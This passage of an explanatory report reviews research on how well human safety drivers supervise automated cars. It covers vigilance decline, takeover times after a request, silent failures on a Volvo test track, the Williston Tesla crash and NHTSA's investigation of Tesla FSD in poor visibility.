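In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen used hazards that were easier to see. They showed 117 licensed drivers, most of them young, a 45-minute video of a drive in which 1,350 oncoming cars passed. Sixty-eight of the cars crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to press a key each time. They detected 98.7% of these hazards in the first quarter of the drive and 93.8% in the last, so the miss rate rose from 1.3% to 6.2%. If the automation's failure rate stayed the same, a safety driver who deteriorated this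 much would miss nearly five times as many failures in the last quarter of the drive as in the first.

### Misses and false alarms

Automation can fail by missing a hazard or by reacting to one that isn't there. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) compared how these errors affect drivers. They had 48 people travel through a simulated suburb in a car with automatic emergency braking. Depending on the condition, the system missed some hazards, performed perfectly or gave false alarms. Participants then faced a potentially fatal failure. Those whose system had been less sensitive were more vigilant and handled the failure better. The researchers describe the car as Level 3, but drivers had to monitor it for failures, which SAE International would class as Level 2.

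In an earlier simulator experiment by the same group, each driver had nine encounters with the braking system before it failed to detect a pedestrian. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better able to avoid the pedestrian than those who had experienced perfect performance or false alarms. Mahr and colleagues (2010) draw on earlier research to explain that false alarms make people slower to obey an alert or lead them to ignore it, while misses make people rely less on the system and check the scene for themselves. A car that often brakes unnecessarily may therefore annoy drivers without making them watch the road more closely.

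This doesn't mean a developer should let the software miss more hazards, because the extra failures could outweigh the gain in vigilance. Fu and colleagues measured how drivers coped with a critical failure, not how many crashes the car and driver would have together over thousands of miles. They also found that drivers did significantly worse at higher levels of automation, whichever way the system tended to err.

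### Eye movements and brain activity

Recent studies have measured attention more directly, by recording where drivers look. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The simulated car could drive itself at Level 3, and participants had no other task, such as reading. They looked consistently at the road when driving manually, but for long periods at a tablet when the car drove itself. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road in manual driving and 41% in automated driving.

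People who look at the road less may still be supervising the car. The tablet in the simulator displayed upcoming roadworks and a rating of how well the car perceived its surroundings, so someone reading it may have been checking on the automation. People can also look straight at a hazard without noticing it. Researchers therefore can't use eye-tracking data to estimate how likely people are to miss a failure unless they also stage failures and count how many are detected.

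Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded drivers' electrical brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). On a German test track, 23 adults spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising a Level 2 car and 17 in a Level 3 car. Both the EEG and the participants' own ratings indicated a lower workload and more sleepiness at Level 3 than in manual driving. Workload did not differ between Level 2 and manual driving.

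The Level 2 result is the relevant one for safety drivers, who also have to watch constantly. It suggests that supervising a car can take as much mental effort as driving it, at least for a quarter of an hour. The Level 3 participants had less reason to stay alert, because the researchers had told them the car would give advance warning if they needed to take over.

### Three explanations for the decline

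Psychologists disagree about why people stop noticing rare events. Some favor the overload explanation, that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Others favor the underload explanation, that watching is so monotonous that the watcher becomes drowsy or starts thinking about other things.

A third explanation is that people sensibly give less attention to a source that seldom fails. In a simple model, watching for another second is worthwhile if

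p × L > c

where p is the probability that a failure occurs in that second, L is the loss that the watcher would prevent by noticing it, and c is the cost of not attending to something else. Making the automation ten times more reliable reduces the benefit of watching to a tenth. If there is nothing else to do, c is close to zero and watching remains worthwhile even when p is tiny. The choice can be rational for the watcher and still bad for everyone else, since a driver may give too little weight to a pedestrian's loss.

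The explanations lead to different predictions about how well people detect failures.

| Explanation | If there is more to inspect | If someone occasionally asks an unrelated question | If failures become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Worse | No better, possibly worse | Little direct effect |
| Underload | Better | Better | Worse |
| Rational allocation | Depends on what is at stake | Worse while the question lasts | Worse if other tasks compete |

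In Greenlee and colleagues' follow-up, drivers missed more hazards when they had more vehicles to inspect. This result favours the overload explanation, but a harder task can lower performance from the first minute without tiring anyone. If overload were the cause, performance should also decline faster over time in the harder conditions, and the study did not establish that it did.

Mishler and Chen found evidence for underload by interrupting some participants during the drive with eight simple questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. They detected 98.0% of hazards on average, compared with 94.5% for participants who heard no questions. A third group had to look around the simulated road to answer its questions and did no better than the group without questions. Mishler and Chen conclude that both explanations are partly right, because an interruption re-engages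 a bored watcher but the benefit disappears if answering also requires the eyes. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also note that too much or too little mental work can impair vigilance.

Rational allocation explains well why complacency appeared in the cockpit studies only when people had other tasks, and why Fu and colleagues' drivers were more vigilant after misses. It does not explain why people who faced seven failures every ten minutes watched no better than people who faced two. In Fu's dissertation, *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control* (2019), the severity of a first failure did not seem to affect how drivers performed in a later one. If drivers were weighing the possible loss, a severe failure should have made them more careful.

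Part of the decline in the driving studies may reflect what participants learned about how common hazards were. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity, the ability to tell a hazard from a harmless event, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the watcher requires before responding. If p is now the share of events that are hazards, an ideal watcher responds when the evidence favours a hazard by at least this ratio:

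(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the 2019 study, 10% of the vehicles in the practice drive were dangerous, compared with 5.33% in the main drive. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this raises the required ratio from 9 to about 18. Even a perfectly alert driver who learned that dangerous vehicles were rarer would press the button less often and miss more of them. Detections and false alarms both fell in that study, as the formula predicts. But sensitivity fell too, and in the 2018 study detections declined while false alarms stayed stable, so participants were also getting worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

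### From the simulator to the road

Failures were far more common in these experiments than they are on the road. At the faster pace in Greenlee and colleagues' follow-up, drivers met 64 hazards in 40 miles, or one every 0.6 miles. Software that fails once in 10,000 miles fails 16,000 times less often. Frequent failures give participants a reason to keep watching, so the experiments probably understate how many failures a real safety driver would miss. But drivers in the simulator had to judge a vehicle every two to four seconds, each time from a brief glimpse in fog. If overload causes much of the decline in attention, the experiments could overstate how quickly attention fades on an ordinary road.

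Because the sessions are short, the studies probably also overstate how well a safety driver would watch over a full shift. Green, in *Death By Uber 3*, cites a simulator study by the engineer Missy Cummings in which the average driver on a dull road began to lose attention after 20 minutes, and some after only eight. A 40-minute experiment can capture that early loss, but not the trust a safety driver develops in the car over months of smooth driving. But detection levelled off after ten minutes in the 2019 study, and in Mishler and Chen's it was no lower in the last quarter than in the third, so it would be wrong to extend the early decline in a straight line over eight hours.

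Participants also know they are being tested. Green argues that this puts them on their best behaviour, so attention in everyday driving will be much worse. Greenlee and colleagues also removed the most obvious distractions by taking away participants' phones and watches. But students who take part for course credit in a simulator, where they can't be injured, have less reason to concentrate than a driver whose life is at risk. Fear of a crash could make real drivers more attentive than participants, at least until long experience of smooth driving reduces that fear.

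The researchers chose events that the automation would miss and that people could in principle see. They did not test whether the conditions that defeat real sensors also make hazards hard for people to see, so the results don't show whether people and machines tend to fail at the same time. Pressing a button is also easier than regaining control of a car, and a participant who pressed it in time might still have crashed.

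Most of these detection experiments also lacked a comparison group that drove manually. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues note in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* that performance on detection tasks declines with time in manual driving too, so some of the 30% drop in the 2018 study might have occurred without automation. Merat and Jamson did make the comparison in a 2009 simulator study that Green describes. When a vehicle emerged from the left, manual drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds and people supervising a highly automated car in about 2.4 seconds.

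## Simulator and test-track studies of taking over

Most of the vigilance experiments measured only whether people notice a hazard. Studies in simulators and on closed tracks test whether drivers can then regain control of a moving car. Researchers stage failures and record how long drivers take to respond and whether they crash.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps. The driver notices a problem or hears a request, looks at the road, works out what is happening there, chooses a response, starts to steer or brake, and then stabilises the car. The steps can overlap, and drivers often get their hands to the wheel while they are still scanning the scene.

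Drivers don't always look at the road immediately after a takeover request. In a 2024 gaze study that Cai and colleagues cite, drivers turned to the instruments after the request and spent up to 40% of their gaze there before resuming manual control.

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes two endpoints they have used. The earlier is motor readiness, when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button. The later is the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

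Drivers reach motor readiness in about the same time whatever the traffic situation, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is largely a reflex. Having their hands on the wheel within two seconds is therefore poor evidence that they are ready, because it doesn't show whether they have understood the situation ahead, such as a crashed lorry.

A deliberate input is better evidence of a takeover, but it only marks the start of a manoeuvre, and a driver who responds promptly can still swerve into an occupied lane. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) notes that simulator studies have found worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation.

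A silent failure makes the third step harder, because the driver also has to work out, without any signal, that the car will not deal with the hazard.

### Silent failures on a Volvo test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well drivers make that judgement. They ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of them automation developers or professional test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour, steering and controlling its speed almost flawlessly. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object earlier, from a bend more than ten seconds away.

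| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief | None | None, because the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 |
| 3, first half | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road | 7 |
| 3, second half | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

In the first experiment, drivers were asked only to supervise. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car in front swerved. Only one driver started to steer before the automatic braking began.

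In the other two experiments the car did not respond to the object. As intended, the reminders got drivers to spend far more of the approach looking ahead. But 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, still hit the object while looking at it. Sixteen of the 21 had been told in the class that the car would not detect objects on the road. Holding the wheel made no clear difference either, since the gap between nine crashes and seven could easily be chance.

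Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of these 76 drivers to time the stages of their responses. They compared drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation with those who reported low trust. Both groups typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers then steered about 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers about 1.1 seconds. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 high-trust drivers. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never steered.

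Most of the delay therefore came after drivers had noticed something. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake wait longer to act as an obstacle grows larger in the windscreen. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they had to act. But they rated their trust after the crash, when they had a reason to explain why they had done nothing, so the link between trust and crashing may be weaker than it looks.

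The 28% directly measures the probability that a driver will miss one kind of failure. With only 76 drivers in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. An assumed miss rate of one in 100 for drivers watching the road would have been too low by a factor of nearly 30 in this situation.

The rate might be lower in traffic, where a crash has consequences. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some thought that hitting it on a test track would probably not be dangerous. No group drove manually, so nobody knows how many drivers would have hit the object without automation. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when supervising a Level 2 car than when driving manually.

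### Displays that expose silent failures

Drivers may crash because they wrongly expect the car to act, and a display of what the car has detected might correct that expectation. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group had no aid. The others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. Each driver faced six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A failure appeared on the display as a missing box or as a planned path that ran through the hazard.

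Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but drivers with a display reported better awareness of the situation, and those who reported better awareness took over more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help indirectly, by improving awareness. That conclusion is shaky because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted. But with only 12 drivers per display, the study could have missed a moderate direct benefit.

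The boxes raised awareness the most, while both displays with the planned path raised trust. On the Volvo track, every driver who crashed had high trust, so a display that raises trust could do harm unless it also makes failures easier to see.

The experiment also defined success generously. Drivers succeeded if they turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10%, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted only about 1.1 seconds before the end of the event, so some of those counted as successful might have crashed anyway.

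### How long drivers take after a request

Far more experiments have examined takeover requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies concerned Level 3 automation or higher, though some concerned Level 2 or had no takeover request. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. People often quote this standard deviation as the variation between individual drivers, but it is the variation between the averages for each condition.

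Average takeover times across conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. Takeover times therefore reflect how quickly people choose to act as well as how quickly they can. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

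The time budget, which is the time from the request until the automation can no longer cope, has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues quote average takeover times from a review by Eriksson and Stanton for the four most common budgets. The last column is the budget minus the takeover time.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
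| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

When drivers had the longest of these time budgets rather than the shortest, they used nearly half of the extra time before starting to act and left the rest for the manoeuvre. The figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared two warning times in one experiment. BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 120 kilometres per hour while they did a visual search task on a tablet. The car ahead then swerved, revealing an accident blocking the lane, and a tone sounded either five or seven seconds before the participants' car would have hit it. The researchers compared 28 of these drivers with 13 who drove the same route manually and heard no warning.

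With five seconds to take over, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty, but if a car had been in their blind spot, they could have hit it even though they took over in time.

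Drivers who took over also manoeuvred much more violently than manual drivers. With the five-second budget, their peak acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, compared with 2.9 for manual drivers in the same situation. With the seven-second budget, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The longer budget did not make drivers' manoeuvres significantly gentler in this small sample.

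Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer, but they say this needs more research. It would also work only if the car recognised the approaching limit early enough to give that much notice.

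### Phones, drowsiness and sleep

Drivers take over more slowly when they are holding a device. In experiments that tested the same takeover with and without one, Zhang and colleagues found that a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a hands-free visual task, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the difference is probably because the driver has to put a handheld phone down before steering.

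Talking on a phone seems to delay takeovers less. Liang and colleagues report results from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds to begin acting without a task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Denser traffic slowed them more than the conversation did. These times don't measure how well drivers understood the scene, which a conversation could still impair.

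There is much less evidence about drowsiness. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse it directly because many of the experiments did not record it. They found that drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers without a task, but this figure is based on five or fewer studies, and having closed eyes is a milder condition than being asleep.

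The risk is plausible, given the sleepiness that Figalová and colleagues recorded at Level 3, though their study did not include a takeover. When researchers asked the driver who fell asleep on the Volvo track to press the brake after the car had stopped, the driver pressed the accelerator. Studies that count any pedal input as a response would record a quick press of the wrong pedal as a quick takeover.

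### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A five-second deadline can be unsafe even if drivers take over in three seconds on average. Takeover times are skewed to the right, because nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second but some people take two or three times as long as average. Eriksson and colleagues warn that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

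An invented example shows how many drivers could be late. Suppose that individual takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, which is within the range that experiments report. Suppose also that they follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed curve in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The share of drivers who have not acted by a deadline d is then

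P(T > d) = 1 − Φ((ln d − μ) / σ)

where T is the takeover time, Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of T. For this example μ is 0.987 and σ is 0.472.

The deadline for braking comes before the end of the time budget because the car needs room to stop. At 120 kilometres per hour, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 69 metres, which the car would cover in about two seconds at constant speed. A seven-second budget therefore leaves the driver about five seconds to start braking. The last column shows the result for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

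| Time budget | Deadline for braking | Late drivers, skewed distribution | Late drivers, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 s | 41% | 50% |
| 7 s | 5 s | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 s | 8 s | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 12 s | 10 s | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

The two distributions have similar numbers of late drivers at short deadlines, but at eight seconds the skewed one has about 24 times as many, even though the average driver is equally fast in both. The table probably overstates the number of late drivers at short deadlines, because it uses the same distribution for every deadline and real drivers hurry when they have less time.

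A modest increase in the average takeover time can also greatly increase the share of drivers who take over too late. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages. If using a handheld phone raised the mean in the example by 1.33 seconds, or 44%, and the standard deviation by the same proportion, the share of drivers who miss the eight-second deadline would rise from 1.0% to 6.2%.

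More time does not help drivers who do not respond at all. If one driver in 50 is too deeply asleep to react, about 3.0% of drivers miss an eight-second deadline, 2.3% miss a ten-second one, and at least 2% miss any deadline, however long. The car has to protect against these cases, for instance by stopping itself when nobody responds. Average takeover times can also leave these drivers out, because someone who never takes over has no time to include.

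A miss probability of 1% or 2% after a request would still be far lower than the 28% on the Volvo track, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 1% or 2% comes from an invented distribution, and the 28% comes from a test with at most three seconds of warning.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis put participants in a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different average takeover times, which is some reassurance. But as in the vigilance experiments, participants could react more slowly because they were in no real danger, or faster because researchers were present.

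Takeover times from real cars seem to be shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the 2019 analysis. Part of the gap may exist because a manufacturer's test driver is supposed to be watching the road, whereas most participants in the takeover experiments had another task. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an owner would respond while reading.

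Participants also expect something to happen. Many practise a takeover before the experiment starts, as Gold and colleagues' drivers did, so they know the warning sound and what to do. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Drivers may therefore respond more slowly to a first request after months of uneventful driving than most published averages suggest. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang list limits of the analysis, including that participants knew they were in an experiment, that it used averages, and that it did not measure takeover quality.

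Practice with one failure may not prepare drivers for a different one. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift. Five of the 16 then hit the bag, about the same share as among drivers who had seen no earlier failure.

Like the vigilance studies, these experiments end long before drivers get used to the automation. Gold and colleagues' drivers received the takeover request after about 14 minutes. On the Volvo track, some drivers came to rely on the car after half an hour of smooth driving, despite their training, and months of it could strengthen that reliance. Regular use could have the opposite effect if the car often requests a takeover, because each request is practice for the next, but owners of the most capable systems would get the least practice.

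## Situations that are hard for both the automation and the human

On the Volvo test track, the garbage bag and the dummy car were in plain view, and many of the drivers who hit them had expected the car to brake. Other hazards are hard to see or understand even for a driver who is paying full attention. If the automation tends to fail in the same situations, the human's failures are not independent of the automation's, even when the human is alert.

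### The selection effect

People's low crash rate is weaker evidence for using them as backups than it seems, because it averages over all driving, most of it easy. A backup has to act only when the automation has failed or handed over control, often in conditions that are hard for people too. For example, a Level 3 car may reach its limits in heavy rain, which also makes driving harder for the person taking over.

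The covariance formula gives the size of this selection effect. Dividing it by the machine's average failure probability M gives the miss probability:

P(human fails | machine fails) = H + cov(m, h) / M

A driving record can at best estimate H, the human's average failure probability. Good software has a small average failure probability, M, so even a tiny covariance between the two failure probabilities across situations can greatly increase the probability that both fail.

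Suppose low sun affects 1% of driving situations but causes half of the software's failures. A driver misses one hazard in 1,000 in good light and one in ten when facing the sun. Across all driving, the driver misses about 0.2% of hazards. In situations where the software fails, the driver misses about 5%, which is 25 times the overall rate.

An average record can also understate how good a backup is. National crash figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, whom no company should put in a test car. And if the covariance is negative, the miss probability is lower than H.

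### Which conditions affect eyes and sensors

The rows of this table run roughly from the strongest evidence of shared difficulty to the weakest.

| Situation | Human eyes | Vehicle sensors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Dazzled | Cameras dazzled, radar unaffected | Crashes in which cameras failed, but little on what drivers could see |
| Fog and airborne dust | Short range | Short range for cameras, much less effect on radar | The same crashes |
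| Darkness | Short range beyond the headlights | Short range for cameras, no effect on radar | Simulator results for humans |
| Hidden road users | No line of sight | Usually no line of sight | Simulator results for humans |
| Sudden actions by others | Clear view, little time | Clear view, little time | Simulator scenes without separate results |
| Ambiguous roadworks | Clear view, confusing layout | Clear view, confusing layout | One simulator scene without a separate result |

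In the first three rows, the overlap depends on which sensors the developer chose. A camera needs visible light, as the driver's eyes do, so a car that relies on cameras alone is likely to have trouble when its driver does. Radar uses radio waves, so it may detect a stopped lorry that fog hides from both the camera and the driver. Darkness is also relevant to the Tempe crash, which happened at night.

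In the last three rows, the person's eyes and the vehicle's sensors work normally, but both the person and the automation lack information or time. They may still infer different things. A person who sees a ball roll out from behind a parked van may expect a child to follow, even though neither the person nor the sensors can detect one.

### Takeovers in harder scenes

In their silent-failure experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how much harder some of these conditions make a takeover. Half of the 48 drivers drove at midday and half at night, on the same roads with the same traffic. Each driver faced three hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three that were initially hidden, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board.

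The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. Given the overall success rate of 85.5%, these ratios imply success rates of roughly 98% by day and 73% at night, and about 96% with visible hazards and 75% with hidden ones. These percentages are approximate because the statistical model also adjusted for the drivers' awareness and sense of safety. Drivers also had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night, and about 1.1 seconds less with hidden hazards.

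Inattention does not seem to explain the worse results at night. Electrodes on the forearm and calf showed that drivers tensed their muscles in preparation more often at night than by day, and Wang and colleagues suggest that darkness made drivers more vigilant. They also write that drivers reported better awareness at night, but their results show lower ratings. The main evidence for extra vigilance is therefore the muscle recordings and drivers' lower trust in the car.

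The experiment measured only how hard these situations are for the human. It used the same scripted failures for day and night, so the results don't show whether real software fails more often in the dark. The results also combine the three visible hazards, which included roadworks and a parked car pulling out suddenly, so it is unclear which was hardest.

In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, denser traffic delayed drivers by more than a phone conversation did. The phone conversation delayed them by 0.18 seconds, enough time for a car at 120 kilometres per hour to travel 6 metres. Dense traffic can also leave the driver with no empty lane to steer into, a problem that reaction times do not measure.

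### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 kilometres per hour near Williston, Florida, under the control of Autopilot, a Level 2 system. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked or steered to avoid it. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The lorry may have been hard for both Autopilot and the driver to detect.

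The situation was certainly hard for the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, concludes in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, later tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. No manufacturer that NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for such cases in cars up to the 2016 model year.

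An attentive driver should have seen the lorry easily. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness driving behind the lorry reported no glare or obstruction. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. In line-of-sight tests, NHTSA (2018) found that a driver in the Tesla's position could see the top of the lorry from 432 metres away (13 seconds at the car's speed) and all of it from 293 metres (9 seconds).

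The driver did not need to act at first, because the lorry was in its turning lane and the Tesla had the right of way. But hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 68 metres, so the driver could have started braking as late as two seconds before the impact. Highway design guidelines allow 8.2 seconds for a lorry to make such a turn, so the lorry was probably crossing the road for several seconds.

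The driver had set the cruising speed about two minutes before the crash. According to EHS Today (2017), the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot. That doesn't prove the driver was looking elsewhere, but someone who noticed the lorry late would probably have braked or swerved at the last moment. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs in the car driver. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation, and said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods.

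The scene may have been somewhat difficult for people. The lorry driver had a similar line of sight and no automation to rely on, yet turned in front of the car. The Tesla was going 14 kilometres per hour over the speed limit, which could have made the gap harder to judge. The lorry driver had also used marijuana, though NTSB could not determine whether this affected him. Still, inattention explains the Tesla driver's complete lack of response much better than the difficulty of the scene does.

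Tesla could have prevented this joint failure without making the driver more attentive, by limiting where Autopilot worked. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for roads with entry and exit ramps and normally no cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on other roads. The NTSB argued that Level 2 systems should work only in the conditions their manufacturers designed them for.

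### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), another Level 2 system, concerns reduced visibility, which could plausibly be too difficult for both the software and the driver. The agency began in October 2024 with four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

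In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes from Tesla's responses, and in these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

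In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* describes as a key step towards a possible recall. The agency estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. It is also examining six more recent incidents, and believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by 12 August. One question in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for intervening.

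That explanation assumes that drivers could have avoided the crashes if they had known. Some may not have been able to see the hazard, although a driver facing the sun can lower a visor or lean to one side. An earlier alert would help a driver who could see but was relying on FSD. If the driver couldn't see either, the car would have to slow down before it reached the hazard.

The nine crashes can't be used to estimate a miss probability, because they include only cases in which both the software and the driver failed. When a driver notices that FSD has lost the car ahead and brakes in time, there is no crash to report. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but those figures would not show how much of the driving was in glare or fog.

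### Failures that people find easy

Humans and machines also make different mistakes. People readily understand a police officer's wave or a mattress on the road, while software may have had few examples to learn from. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by FSD, which seem to happen most often at intersections and may extend to railway crossings. An attentive person should rarely miss an active railway crossing, but *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of FSD failing to stop at one and nearly driving into a train.

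A human can therefore be a valuable backup for many failures, but only while paying attention, as the Williston crash showed. NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11, Lambert reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). Drivers can usually see a stopped vehicle in time during the day, but an unlit one at night may be hard for anyone to see.

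Strigini and colleagues separate two benefits of a second channel: a second chance to catch a random lapse, and diversity, which comes from systematic differences in which cases are hard for each channel. They point out that a program could be very useful if it found the cancers that radiologists tend to miss, even if it did much worse on most others.

The same reasoning could lead a developer to prefer software that is less reliable on its own. In an invented example, 5% of demands occur in fog, and the human fails on 1% of demands in clear conditions and 30% in fog.

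| | Software A | Software B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in clear conditions | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fails in fog | 2% | 0.2% |
| Fails overall | 0.195% | 0.39% |
| Human misses its failures | 16% | 1.7% |
| Both fail | 0.031% | 0.0068% |

Software B fails twice as often as A, but the human and B fail at the same time less than a quarter as often as the human and A. B could be the software in a car with radar that performs well in fog but makes more mistakes in clear weather, when the driver can correct them. This advantage disappears if the driver stops watching, because the car then crashes whenever the software fails.

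### Measuring the overlap

A developer could measure the selection effect by having alert people drive manually through two sets of scenes in a simulator. One set would contain scenes in which the developer's software failed, including those where a safety driver prevented a crash. The other would be a random sample of ordinary scenes. If people missed 5% of hazards in the first set and 0.5% in the second, they would be ten times as likely to miss a hazard in scenes where the software failed.

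Comparing alert manual drivers with people who supervise the automation in the same scenes would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of supervising. If the supervisors missed 25% of the hazards and the manual drivers missed 5%, difficulty alone would account for a fifth of the supervisors' misses. The rest would come from inattention or from waiting too long for the car to act.

Researchers need to test visibility separately, because a simulator screen can't reproduce the brightness of the sun. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Researchers could measure the same distances for human drivers on a test track. To estimate the probability of a miss in real traffic from these results, they would also need to know how often cars encounter each condition and how often drivers intervene successfully in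 it.

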